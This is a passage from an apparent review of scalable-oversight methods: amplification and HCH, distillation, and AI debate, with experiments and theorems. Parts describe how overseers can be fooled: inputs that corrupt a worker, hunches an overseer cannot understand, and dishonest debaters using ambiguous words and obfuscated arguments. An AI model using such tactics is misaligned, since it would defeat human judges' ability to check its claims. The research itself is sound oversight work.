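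This argument is a reasonable defence of amplification in the long run, but any actual system could still fall well short of human performance. If each worker in an amplified system saw only a small part of an X-ray, the system would read X-rays less well than a radiologist until it had relearned the skill from many scans. How long that took would depend on how many scans it could get.

Other sceptics ask how able the people in the tree need to be, since someone of median mathematical ability seems unlikely to prove Fermat's last theorem, however many times they are copied. Defenders of HCH answer that developers can pick an excellent person and train them for the role. Perhaps there would be no limit to what a tree of some people could do, even if there would be for most. The sceptics reply that even Euclid, an outstanding mathematician, might spend all his time reading definitions if each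 copy had only a few hours, because the modern proof rests on many layers of concepts. The gap between a median person and an outstanding one looks small compared with the gap between Euclid's knowledge and that proof.

A big enough tree could skip the concepts and check every possible string of symbols to see whether it is a valid proof. If the notation has 50 symbols and the proof is only 1,000 symbols long, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings. A tree with ten sub-questions at each level would need about 1,700 levels to cover them. HCH allows this in principle, but that doesn't mean a real system could learn to imitate it. The search would also turn up strings that are not valid proofs but are very good at persuading whoever reads them.

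### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is an awkward case for factored cognition, because his results seemed to arrive without any steps to hand out. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a puzzle that he once answered on the spot. A street has houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. What are *n* and *x*? A little algebra turns the condition into

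$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A tree of workers can solve this without any insight. Each of 451 workers takes one value of *n* and checks whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Only one succeeds, with *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. Such an answer exists because the condition can be rewritten as $(2n+1)^2 - 2(2x)^2 = 1$, and every second fraction in the standard sequence of approximations to $\sqrt{2}$ gives a solution: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. With 577/408, 2*n* + 1 is 577 and 2*x* is 408, which gives the same house as before. Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

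The work of checking results like Ramanujan's can be split up well. He left nearly 3,900, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. The post's author doubts that discovery can be split up in the same way, knows of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and sees no reason to expect explicit, verbal steps to reproduce his intuitions.

It matters for oversight whether HCH could keep up with an AI that worked in this way. HCH *epistemically dominates* a computation if, roughly, it knows everything relevant that the computation could be said to know, which would make HCH hard to fool as an overseer. To dominate a theorem-proving AI that relied on hunches like Ramanujan's, HCH would need whatever knowledge lay behind the hunches.

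A reply to the post suggests that the people in the tree could take the AI apart, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way, but expresses doubt that they could do so with little computation. Christiano assumes that HCH with a budget of *kN*, for some small number *k*, dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of *N*. However, understanding a tangled algorithm might require new theory and far more computation than running it. If *N* is a million steps and *k* is 10, Christiano's assumption allows ten million steps for understanding the algorithm. If understanding it takes *N*² steps, the overseer needs a trillion, which is 100,000 times its allowance.

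An overseer could instead reject any computation that it fails to understand within *kN* steps. This would protect oversight but reduce performance, since the system would have to give up useful hunches that nobody can explain.

Christiano suggests replacing strokes of insight with search, by generating a great many ideas of the sort that people have and evaluating each one. This works best when evaluation is much easier than discovery, as it was for Ramanujan's formulas. A new research programme is harder to evaluate, because its value may take years of further work to become clear.

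### How much should each overseer see?

Christiano's examples give each worker a day, but some of his plans would let a worker see very little. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers had conflated. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. It can pass larger material on to other copies but cannot look at it. Christiano guessed that $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and that $10^{30}$ would probably not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set allows phrases of two words and the larger allows phrases of about seven. For greyscale images, the limits are 6 pixels and 24.

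Such a severe limit is meant to guard against inputs that might corrupt a worker, such as a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or an image that exploits a quirk of the human brain. The corrupted worker could then pass the same input on to others. If each worker in a tree of 111,111 has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting such an input, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10%, and at one in ten thousand per worker it is practically certain. Developers may be able to verify that no possible input would corrupt a worker if the set of inputs is small enough.

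Low-bandwidth oversight greatly reduces what the system can do. Saunders points out that a lookup table of the person's responses to every input in the set could replace the person. So anyone who doubts that a vast network of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. A person who sees two words at a time will translate a sentence worse than one who reads the whole sentence. Christiano accepts this, and suggests that the system could learn to use outside translators safely instead.

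Translation is one example of a wider loss. People have a lot of knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task, and they cannot explain much of it. Workers who see only a small part of the task cannot use this knowledge, so somebody has to devise explicit methods for them beforehand. Saunders concludes that the AI would learn from these methods and would not reason much like a person.

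Christiano tested how much explicit methods might achieve with a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of "AI safety via debate". Two players try to convince a judge about the contents of an image that the judge cannot see. One player says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear is pointy because two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate it from the background. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. An amplified system could work through the same claims in reverse, from pixels to ears to cat. However, three informal rounds are weak evidence, and they tested only whether an honest player could defend the right answer, which a tree of workers would have to find unaided.

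Language models that read whole documents are high-bandwidth workers, so results from them overstate how well a low-bandwidth system would perform, particularly on tasks where meaning depends on the whole text. Saunders argues that if high-bandwidth oversight fails at something, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too.

### Years of thought and minutes of thought

Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, or 120,000 turns of ten minutes. For some problems, it makes little difference whether one person works for years or many copies of that person work for ten minutes each. For example, someone choosing where to live might compare hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, on safety, price and other features. They could do this alone over several years, or many copies of them could do it in an afternoon, with each copy looking at one feature of one neighbourhood and others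 combining the reports.

A scientific theory is different because each worker has to catch up before adding anything. If each of *n* workers has time *T* and needs time *c* to understand what the others have done, their useful work is

$$W = n \cdot \max(0,\ T - c)$$

If each worker has a week and needs two days to catch up, each contributes five days of work. But even a million workers would contribute nothing if they had only two days each. A single long-lived person spends the catch-up time *c* gradually and keeps what they learn.

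Good notes reduce *c*, and it is almost zero for a sub-question that needs no background. Christiano proposes spreading what one person would otherwise have to remember across many agents, though he calls it an open question whether this works. But people often don't know in advance which knowledge a sub-question needs. In engineering, for example, the best fix for a laser problem is sometimes a software change, and a worker who knows only about the laser will not think of that.

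Sceptics often cite companies, which have strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well but still struggle to do it. Copies of one person would not have the conflicting interests that economists blame for much of the waste in companies. But small firms whose staff trust one another also have coordination problems, partly because it is hard to know how much trouble a request will cause someone else. Experience in companies is therefore relevant evidence about HCH, though it is unclear how much of the difficulty would disappear among copies.

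### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers take turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Each player had ten minutes, then passed someone new a shared document of notes and the code so far. Ought (2018) described this project, called Relay, as a way to find out how people would divide up work when they didn't have to use a tree of questions.

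In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so the group could have solved many more if they had divided their time sensibly, but they divided it very unevenly. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, while one had a chain of 41, or nearly seven hours of work. Those 41 people made good progress, but a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the whole program and find the mistake in ten minutes.

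A player's account of the experiment fits the formula for *W*. Some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and reading the notes used up the entire turn. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Some players realised that they should spend whole turns tidying the notes for their successors.

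Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, thinks it revealed little about factored cognition in general. The low success rate could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. Goldhaber and Evans also did not carefully compare the results with those of people working alone, and players might have improved with practice. Relay was also a chain, so it tests how well people hand over unfinished work more than how well they answer separate sub-questions. It is fairly convincing evidence that catching up on earlier work takes a lot of time, and the 41-person chain shows that adding people does not necessarily fix this.

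### Judging a film review one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to testing a tree. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Ought showed judges each step without the rest of the argument and asked how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

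The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. After seeing the data, Ought chose the settings below to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Claims sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
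| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have sorted 51% correctly. The judges did get useful information from the arguments, but the data do not show whether adding sub-claims improved on quotations alone. The results were also fragile, since different judges gave very different estimates for the same step, and accuracy on the fullest arguments fell to 59% or 55% under other reasonable settings for combining those estimates.

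Larger trees are less likely to pass because every step must pass. These arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept each sound step independently with probability *q*, a sound argument passes with probability of about $q^{4.2}$, so the observed 42% implies that *q* is roughly 0.81. At that rate, an argument with 50 sound steps would pass about once in 30,000 attempts. At *q* = 0.99, it would pass 61% of the time. Repeated voting, which let MAKER complete a million moves, could raise *q* if the judges' mistakes were random, but many of the mistakes had a common cause.

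One reviewer called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", and these quotations made the false claim that they were in high school look likely. The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, but only through scattered details, such as one character's degree, which the experts could not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Another reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere. The argument was that this was because of the film's politics, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. The rebuttal could only quote the review, so it could not point out what the review didn't say.

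The tree also rejected true claims. One review praised a film by describing at length the small humiliations its heroine puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but hardly any single sentence indicates much about the film's quality. With one common setting, the judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed six of those errors to evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree.

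Ought lists several reasons for caution. Its staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited this kind of argument. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree. Better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words might have helped a good deal. But the film reviews were only about a page long, and few real tasks for an AI overseer would be that short.

Research on paid online crowds had found a similar limit. Soylent, a word-processor add-in from 2010, divided copy-editing among strangers, some of whom marked passages that needed work, while some rewrote them and others voted on the results. This was good enough for proofreading and shortening text. In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied 22 workers in six crowd teams doing web development with a set workflow. The workflow helped the teams coordinate but often kept them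 from changing the plan when circumstances called for it. HCH is more flexible, because each worker can choose new sub-questions after seeing the answers to earlier ones. But a discovery near the bottom of the tree can change the overall plan only if it survives several rounds of summary on the way up.

### From dozens of people to a very large tree

All of these experiments were far smaller than HCH assumes. A tree of 100,000 people could assign thousands to improving the notes and thousands more to working out how to split the problem. Ought expected a five-level tree to judge many claims that a two-level tree could not. Amplification could therefore work even though forty volunteers could never demonstrate it on a hard problem. So success in Ought's experiments would have supported the factored cognition hypothesis much more than their failures count against it.

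A larger tree helps with some of the observed problems more than others. More workers can test a program piece by piece until they find the faulty line, and an expert can have more room to explain how scattered details fit together. But if a worker needs an hour to understand a question and has ten minutes, adding workers doesn't help. Somebody has to find an easier question that leads to the same answer, and there may not be one.

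If language models replace the people, the delay that ruined many relay turns nearly disappears, because a model reads ten pages of notes in seconds. On long programming problems, a system made of models should therefore do much better than Ought's volunteers did. But faster reading doesn't help a worker who never receives the relevant page. The judges who mistook adults for schoolchildren and the model that read a request for a dance as a marriage proposal made the same kind of error, and a faster reader with the same excerpt would probably make it too.

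## What training a fast model adds and loses

Distillation trains one fast model on the amplified system's answers. The fast model usually loses some of that system's abilities, but it can also become more reliable than any single teacher.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest version, the model trains on questions paired with the amplified system's answers and learns to predict the answers. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do something similar. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a large "teacher" model produces prompts, reasoning and answers, and a smaller "student" trains on all three. The student can also pick up the teacher's flaws, such as needlessly long reasoning. Developers can filter out some of the teacher's mistakes. The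 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sampling many attempts at a problem and training only on the correct ones.

In the reward-based version that Christiano and colleagues mention, the amplified system scores the model's own attempts instead.

Either way, the result is a network that answers in a single call, and some skills need more computation than one call provides. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use long multiplication as an example. To work out 384 × 19, a system that makes many calls can split it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single digits and multiplications by ten remain. But a small standard network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when trained on correct answers. The number of calls in a tree can grow exponentially with the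 size of the problem, and in general no single call can reproduce that computation. Evans and colleagues suggest falling back on the slow system for some questions. A developer who did this would have a fast system that might be worse at long multiplication than a schoolchild with pencil and paper, and a slow one that was better at it than any person.

Rohin Shah gave Rice a less mechanical example. People may be very good at social reasoning because evolution selected strongly for it. A network trained on relatively few social situations may end up worse than people at social reasoning while matching them at other things. The example is hypothetical, and today's language models are first trained on a lot of text about how people deal with one another. But a network's skills depend on its architecture, training process and data, which are all very different from a person's. If developers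 notice that a network is weak at a skill, they can add more examples of it to the training data.

### How a copy can beat the people it copies

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players rated below a fixed limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models played at about 1500.

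The models did this through an implicit majority vote. Each model learned how often players choose each move in a given position. A model that picks moves with those same frequencies performs only as well as the players do on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. But if it always picks the most common move, it avoids most blunders, because different players blunder in different ways. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably ones that decided the game.

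Averaging numerical estimates works in a similar way. Suppose that 100 engineers estimate the cost of a bridge, and each makes an independent error of typically £20 million. A model that learns the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only £2 million. Now suppose that they all also use the same outdated steel prices, which make every estimate £15 million too low. If σ is the typical individual error, *b* the shared error and *n* the number of engineers, the typical error of the average is

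$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

One engineer's estimate is then typically wrong by £25 million, and the average of 100 estimates by £15.1 million. Adding a million more engineers would only reduce the error to £15 million. The model is still more accurate than each of the 100 engineers, but it would be less accurate than a careful outsider who used current prices and was typically wrong by £10 million.

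Zhang and colleagues' third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. They attribute this to less variety in the data, which fits the idea that voting cannot remove mistakes that most players make. The successes were also modest, since a rating of 1500 is far below a master's.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cleaner tests, using facts about fictional people and places. The researchers created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing got over 80% right when it always gave its likeliest answer, because about twenty experts agreed on each correct answer while the wrong answers were scattered. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their frequency, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

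A model can also pool what different people know. In another of Abreu and colleagues' tests, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the model became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, similarly argues that language models answer questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write most about water. On conspiracy theories, the people who write most may be the least accurate, so a model that imitates them could do worse than the average person.

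Abreu and colleagues' model did worse when it had to combine facts that no single expert knew together. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it scored over 60%. An amplified system takes that intermediate step by asking a sub-question, so its answers already combine the two facts, and the fast model only has to learn the result.

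The fast model is also more consistent than a person. Cunningham notes that one person's answers to the same question vary a good deal, while a model can give thousands of answers without a drop in quality. A model may also fit data better than people do. In research dating from the 1950s, simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few measurements.

Training on reward can also make a model better at a task than its overseer, because people often recognise good work that they could not produce. Cunningham cites a test in which a model trained on human ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. If the effect is real, an overseer who can recognise a good contract could train a model to draft better contracts than the overseer can.

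In Cunningham's analysis, a model can beat the best single person over a range of questions by averaging and pooling alone. To beat the best specialist on each question, it would need something more, such as combining knowledge in new ways or using skills that people cannot put into words. A system could therefore outperform every individual on general knowledge long before it outperformed a hydrologist on questions about water.

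### More demonstrations or harder ones?

Evans and colleagues arrange tasks in levels, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder for people than the last. People supply solutions to the tasks in T₀ and examples of how to split a task at any level into tasks one level down. The model solves T₁ tasks by splitting them, then trains on its own solutions until it can solve T₁ tasks in one call. It can then move on to T₂.

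Rice inferred from this account that the first distilled agent is limited by its training data, because people can provide plenty of solved examples of easy tasks but not enough of hard ones. If training takes 10,000 examples and each is an exam question that takes half an hour, the work adds up to 5,000 hours, which a small team could manage. But a problem like Fermat's last theorem can take an outstanding mathematician years, and nobody will ever write 10,000 such proofs for a training set. On Rice's reading, amplification removes this limit because the amplified system runs without people and can produce hard examples in bulk.

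Rice noticed that this did not match Christiano's descriptions, in which a person does the splitting, which is slow, and the benefit of amplification is *harder* demonstrations, not more of them. Rice could not reconcile the two accounts.

It is easier to get both many examples and hard ones once a model takes over splitting the questions, as one did in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments. That model learned from a program's examples of splitting, but one that learned from a person's could also produce solved questions in bulk. Whether the system gains more from quantity or from difficulty depends on the domain. If people can do the work but only slowly, more demonstrations may be enough to bring the fast model up to their level. To exceed people, the system needs correct answers to questions that no person could answer in the time allowed, and it can get them only if those questions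 can be split up. Where they can't be, further rounds produce only easier examples, which make the model faster and more consistent but don't enable it to answer the harder questions.

### The precedent in board games

Game-playing programs had already surpassed human players using a similar method. Anthony, Tian and Barber described expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A slow search looks ahead through possible moves, a fast network learns to copy the search's choices, and the network then guides the next search. Progress in each round depends on how much better the search is than the network and how closely the new network matches the search.

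Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. An earlier attempt by other researchers to copy search on Atari games had fallen well short of the search, even with 800,000 examples. The Hex network did better, partly because its training kept adding positions from the network's own games, so it learned what to do in situations it reached. It won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When the network guided the search, the two together won 97% of games against the plain search, while a plain search given twice the effort won only 56%.

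A network's strength also depends on what it is trained to copy. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned how much of the search went to each move. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 rating points stronger because its mistakes tended to be less serious. So counting how often a fast model disagrees with the system it copies is not enough to measure what it has lost.

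The most famous case is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move and trained its network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. After three days of training that started from random play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

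The exact feedback was the winner of each finished game, which a computer can determine without error from the rules of Go, even for millions of simulated games. Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks with no such external objective, where the goal is implicit in how a person coordinates the helpers. Go is therefore strong evidence that repeated search and copying can make a system better than people, but only where the feedback is accurate.

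A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also shows how much weaker a fast model can be than the same model with search. It was rated 5,185 with search, but the network alone was rated 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 and well below the one that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). On this scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. The network alone was probably weaker than the best human players, though with search it was far stronger than all of them.

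AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from people, even though it trained only on Go, where feedback is perfect. Beginners learn early about ladders, forced capture sequences that can cross the whole board, but the program learned them only much later in training.

### Training with and without an answer key

Language models now use long reasoning roughly as Go programs used search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in mathematics and programming, rewarding correct final answers is enough for models to discover sophisticated ways of reasoning. Small models often do better by copying a large model's reasoning than by learning through trial and error. A newer method, which gives a model feedback on each token of its own attempts, reaches similar results with 10 to 100 times less computation.

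Training can also make later amplification more effective. *InftyThink+* (2026) tested models that reason in several rounds and carry a summary from each round to the next. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, extra rounds soon stopped helping before reinforcement learning, but helped more after it, though with diminishing returns.

The gains have been much smaller where there is no answer key. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same models with and without long reasoning. For one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning raised the AIME mathematics score from 24.6 to 73.9, but raised the score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, only from 78.2 to 79.1. The high starting score does not explain the small gain, because reasoning raised the model's score on an easier mathematics test from 88.2 to 97.5. The models improved in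 mathematics by checking their work and abandoning approaches that failed, but when writing they mostly planned and hardly checked anything.

Liu and colleagues then built a better teacher for writing. One model wrote a draft, a second scored it against a list of criteria and commented on it, and the first revised it. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3,000 examples of the process. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7. Reinforcement learning with another model as judge then raised it to 83.8, close to the 85.9 scored by GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025.

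This kind of training can work without an answer key, but what it improves depends on what the judge can detect. On DiscoX, a translation test, the same small model's accuracy score rose only from 18.8 to 23.5, compared with 42.6 for GPT-5. It had nearly caught up on general writing but not on translation accuracy. Because a language model supplied the reward, some of the improvement may be in qualities that language models rate highly but human readers would not notice.

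Other substitutes for an answer key have narrower uses. A developer can reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, but *SARL* (2026) notes that this assumes a consensus answer, which open-ended questions may not have. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used a model to compare pairs of texts and reports stable training on creative writing. A judge can rank two poems without anyone defining a correct poem, but the ranking can only be as good as the judge's taste.

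### From easy tasks to hard ones

If skill learned on easy tasks carried over to hard ones, developers could train a model on tasks whose answers people can check, then use it on tasks whose answers they can't. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and reasoning. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models and divided each set into ten levels of difficulty. Then they trained seven models on one level at a time.

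Training at one level helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and models sometimes did worse than they had with no training. This is less of a problem for iterated amplification, because each round should move up only one level. But the system cannot safely skip a level, and it needs enough good examples at each one.

Someone also has to put the levels in the right order. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, had little to do with what was difficult for the models. So when a person splits a hard question into ones that look easier, some of them may be harder for the model.

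Kordi and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained them only by imitation. Earlier studies disagree. One that they cite found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Another found that models trained to *judge* answers could generalize from easy tasks to hard ones even when models trained to produce answers did not. If that holds generally, training with reward may be a better way than imitation to extend a system beyond what people can demonstrate.

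Reinforcement learning seems to benefit particularly from hard examples. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), small models trained on the hardest two of five difficulty levels did better at every level than models trained on the easiest three. Amplification would have to supply such examples in domains where people cannot.

### How small losses add up

In any domain, a round of amplification adds some ability, *a*, and distillation then loses some, *d*. The system improves only while *a* is larger than *d*. A moderate loss only slows progress if splitting helps a lot, but the same loss can stop progress if splitting helps only a little, so a system may level off well before it reaches an obstruction.

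Errors can also multiply. Suppose that the model starts out perfect on the simplest questions, and that each later question splits into two questions from the round before, both of which must be answered correctly. If copying introduces an error into a fraction δ of answers each round, the share still correct after *n* rounds is

$$(1-\delta)^{2^n-1}$$

| Errors added by copying in each round | Correct after 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 10 rounds |
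|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 36% |
| 1% | 93% | 53% | practically 0 |

After three rounds, the best and worst rows differ by only seven percentage points, and a developer might consider both systems good enough. After ten rounds, when each question contains 1,024 of the simplest questions, the system in the worst row is worthless, while the one in the best row is useful.

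This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that nothing corrects an error once the model has learned it. In practice, the rounds overlap, so the model keeps practising easy questions while it learns harder ones. In Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments, the model learned nearly as fast as one trained on correct answers. Its errors must therefore have stayed small or disappeared later in training, but those tasks had short, exact answers.

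Repeated voting would miss most errors of this kind, because all copies of the fast model have the same training. A check from outside the system is more useful. If AlphaGo Zero's network overvalued a position, the program would lose games from it, and the next round of training would lower the estimate. But if a model learned to give slightly tactless advice, the overseer might not notice, and the next model would learn from that advice.

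## Which questions debate can settle in principle

An amplified system can repeat a mistake for many rounds if nobody notices it. In debate, an opponent wins by pointing the mistake out. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems about how much this helps. The theorems describe idealized debaters and judges, but they show fairly precisely which questions suit debate.

### Why one disputed step can be enough

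*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second AI system reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version. A human judge can look up the version and decide which system is right without reading the rest of the code.

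The judge can infer something about the whole change from the result because the reviewer wanted to win and chose where to attack. If the reviewer's best objection fails, the parts nobody discussed are probably sound too. This inference is only as good as the reviewer's ability to find flaws, and most of the later theory is about what happens when the reviewer can't find them.

### The 2018 theorem

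To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can settle the questions in a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution *x* for *H* to check, the class grows to NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. In a debate with two statements, Alice wins on question *q* if she can find an *x* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

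$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

For example, a computer could count the primes up to $2^{100}$ by testing every number in turn. The running count fits in about 100 bits of memory, but there are about $10^{30}$ numbers to test. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and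 test whether the last number is prime.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

The halving trick also fails for random processes. If Alice simulates 1,000 coin tosses and reports heads every time, Bob cannot point to any single toss as impossible.

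Amplification also reaches PSPACE in theory, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through a tree of sub-questions of polynomial depth. However, debate handles many options better. An amplification tree needs about ten levels to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs. In a debate, two statements are enough, since Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

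### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits of a debate the judge must look at. For essentially every question that debate can settle efficiently, this number is only about log *n* for an input of *n* bits.

The proof has Alice write out the result of every step in the judge's own calculation. Bob then points to one step that does not follow from the steps before it. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of *m* steps, this takes

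$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, or 43 bits for a trillion steps. The judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits in the worst case, because a shorter series of queries could not reach every part of the input.

This result is encouraging because it shows that human reading need not be the bottleneck if Bob can find the flaw. But the transcript that the judge samples from may be enormous, and the theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

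### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found many dishonest tactics and devised rules against most of them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater from earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been argued since, and quote any contradiction to the judge.

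They found no debate rule that could stop what they called obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has many steps, a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A standard test quickly proves that it is not prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors, and doing this for enough values of *X* would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool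 a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it.

Their physics examples are more troubling because the false arguments look like true ones. The dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then supports that sub-claim in the same way. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

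Honest arguments were also long. Two already had about 30 steps when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Over that many steps, small doubts compound into serious doubt about the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can settle far fewer questions than PSPACE contains. Formally, polynomial-time debaters are limited to a class called MA, in which answers have polynomial-length proofs that a polynomial-time checker can verify using random choices. Barnes and Christiano suspect that many important decisions have no such proof. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over many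 cases.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and points to a wrong step, and the human judges only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

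One proposed use of debate is for tasks like drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft a model produces in training. If the debaters can predict how a person would judge each sentence, the person needs to look at only a few.

Their protocol also deals with the coin-toss problem. Both debaters supply a random number for each uncertain step, and the step's outcome depends on the sum, so Alice cannot choose that outcome herself. This works only if small errors in the probabilities of individual steps do not greatly change the final result.

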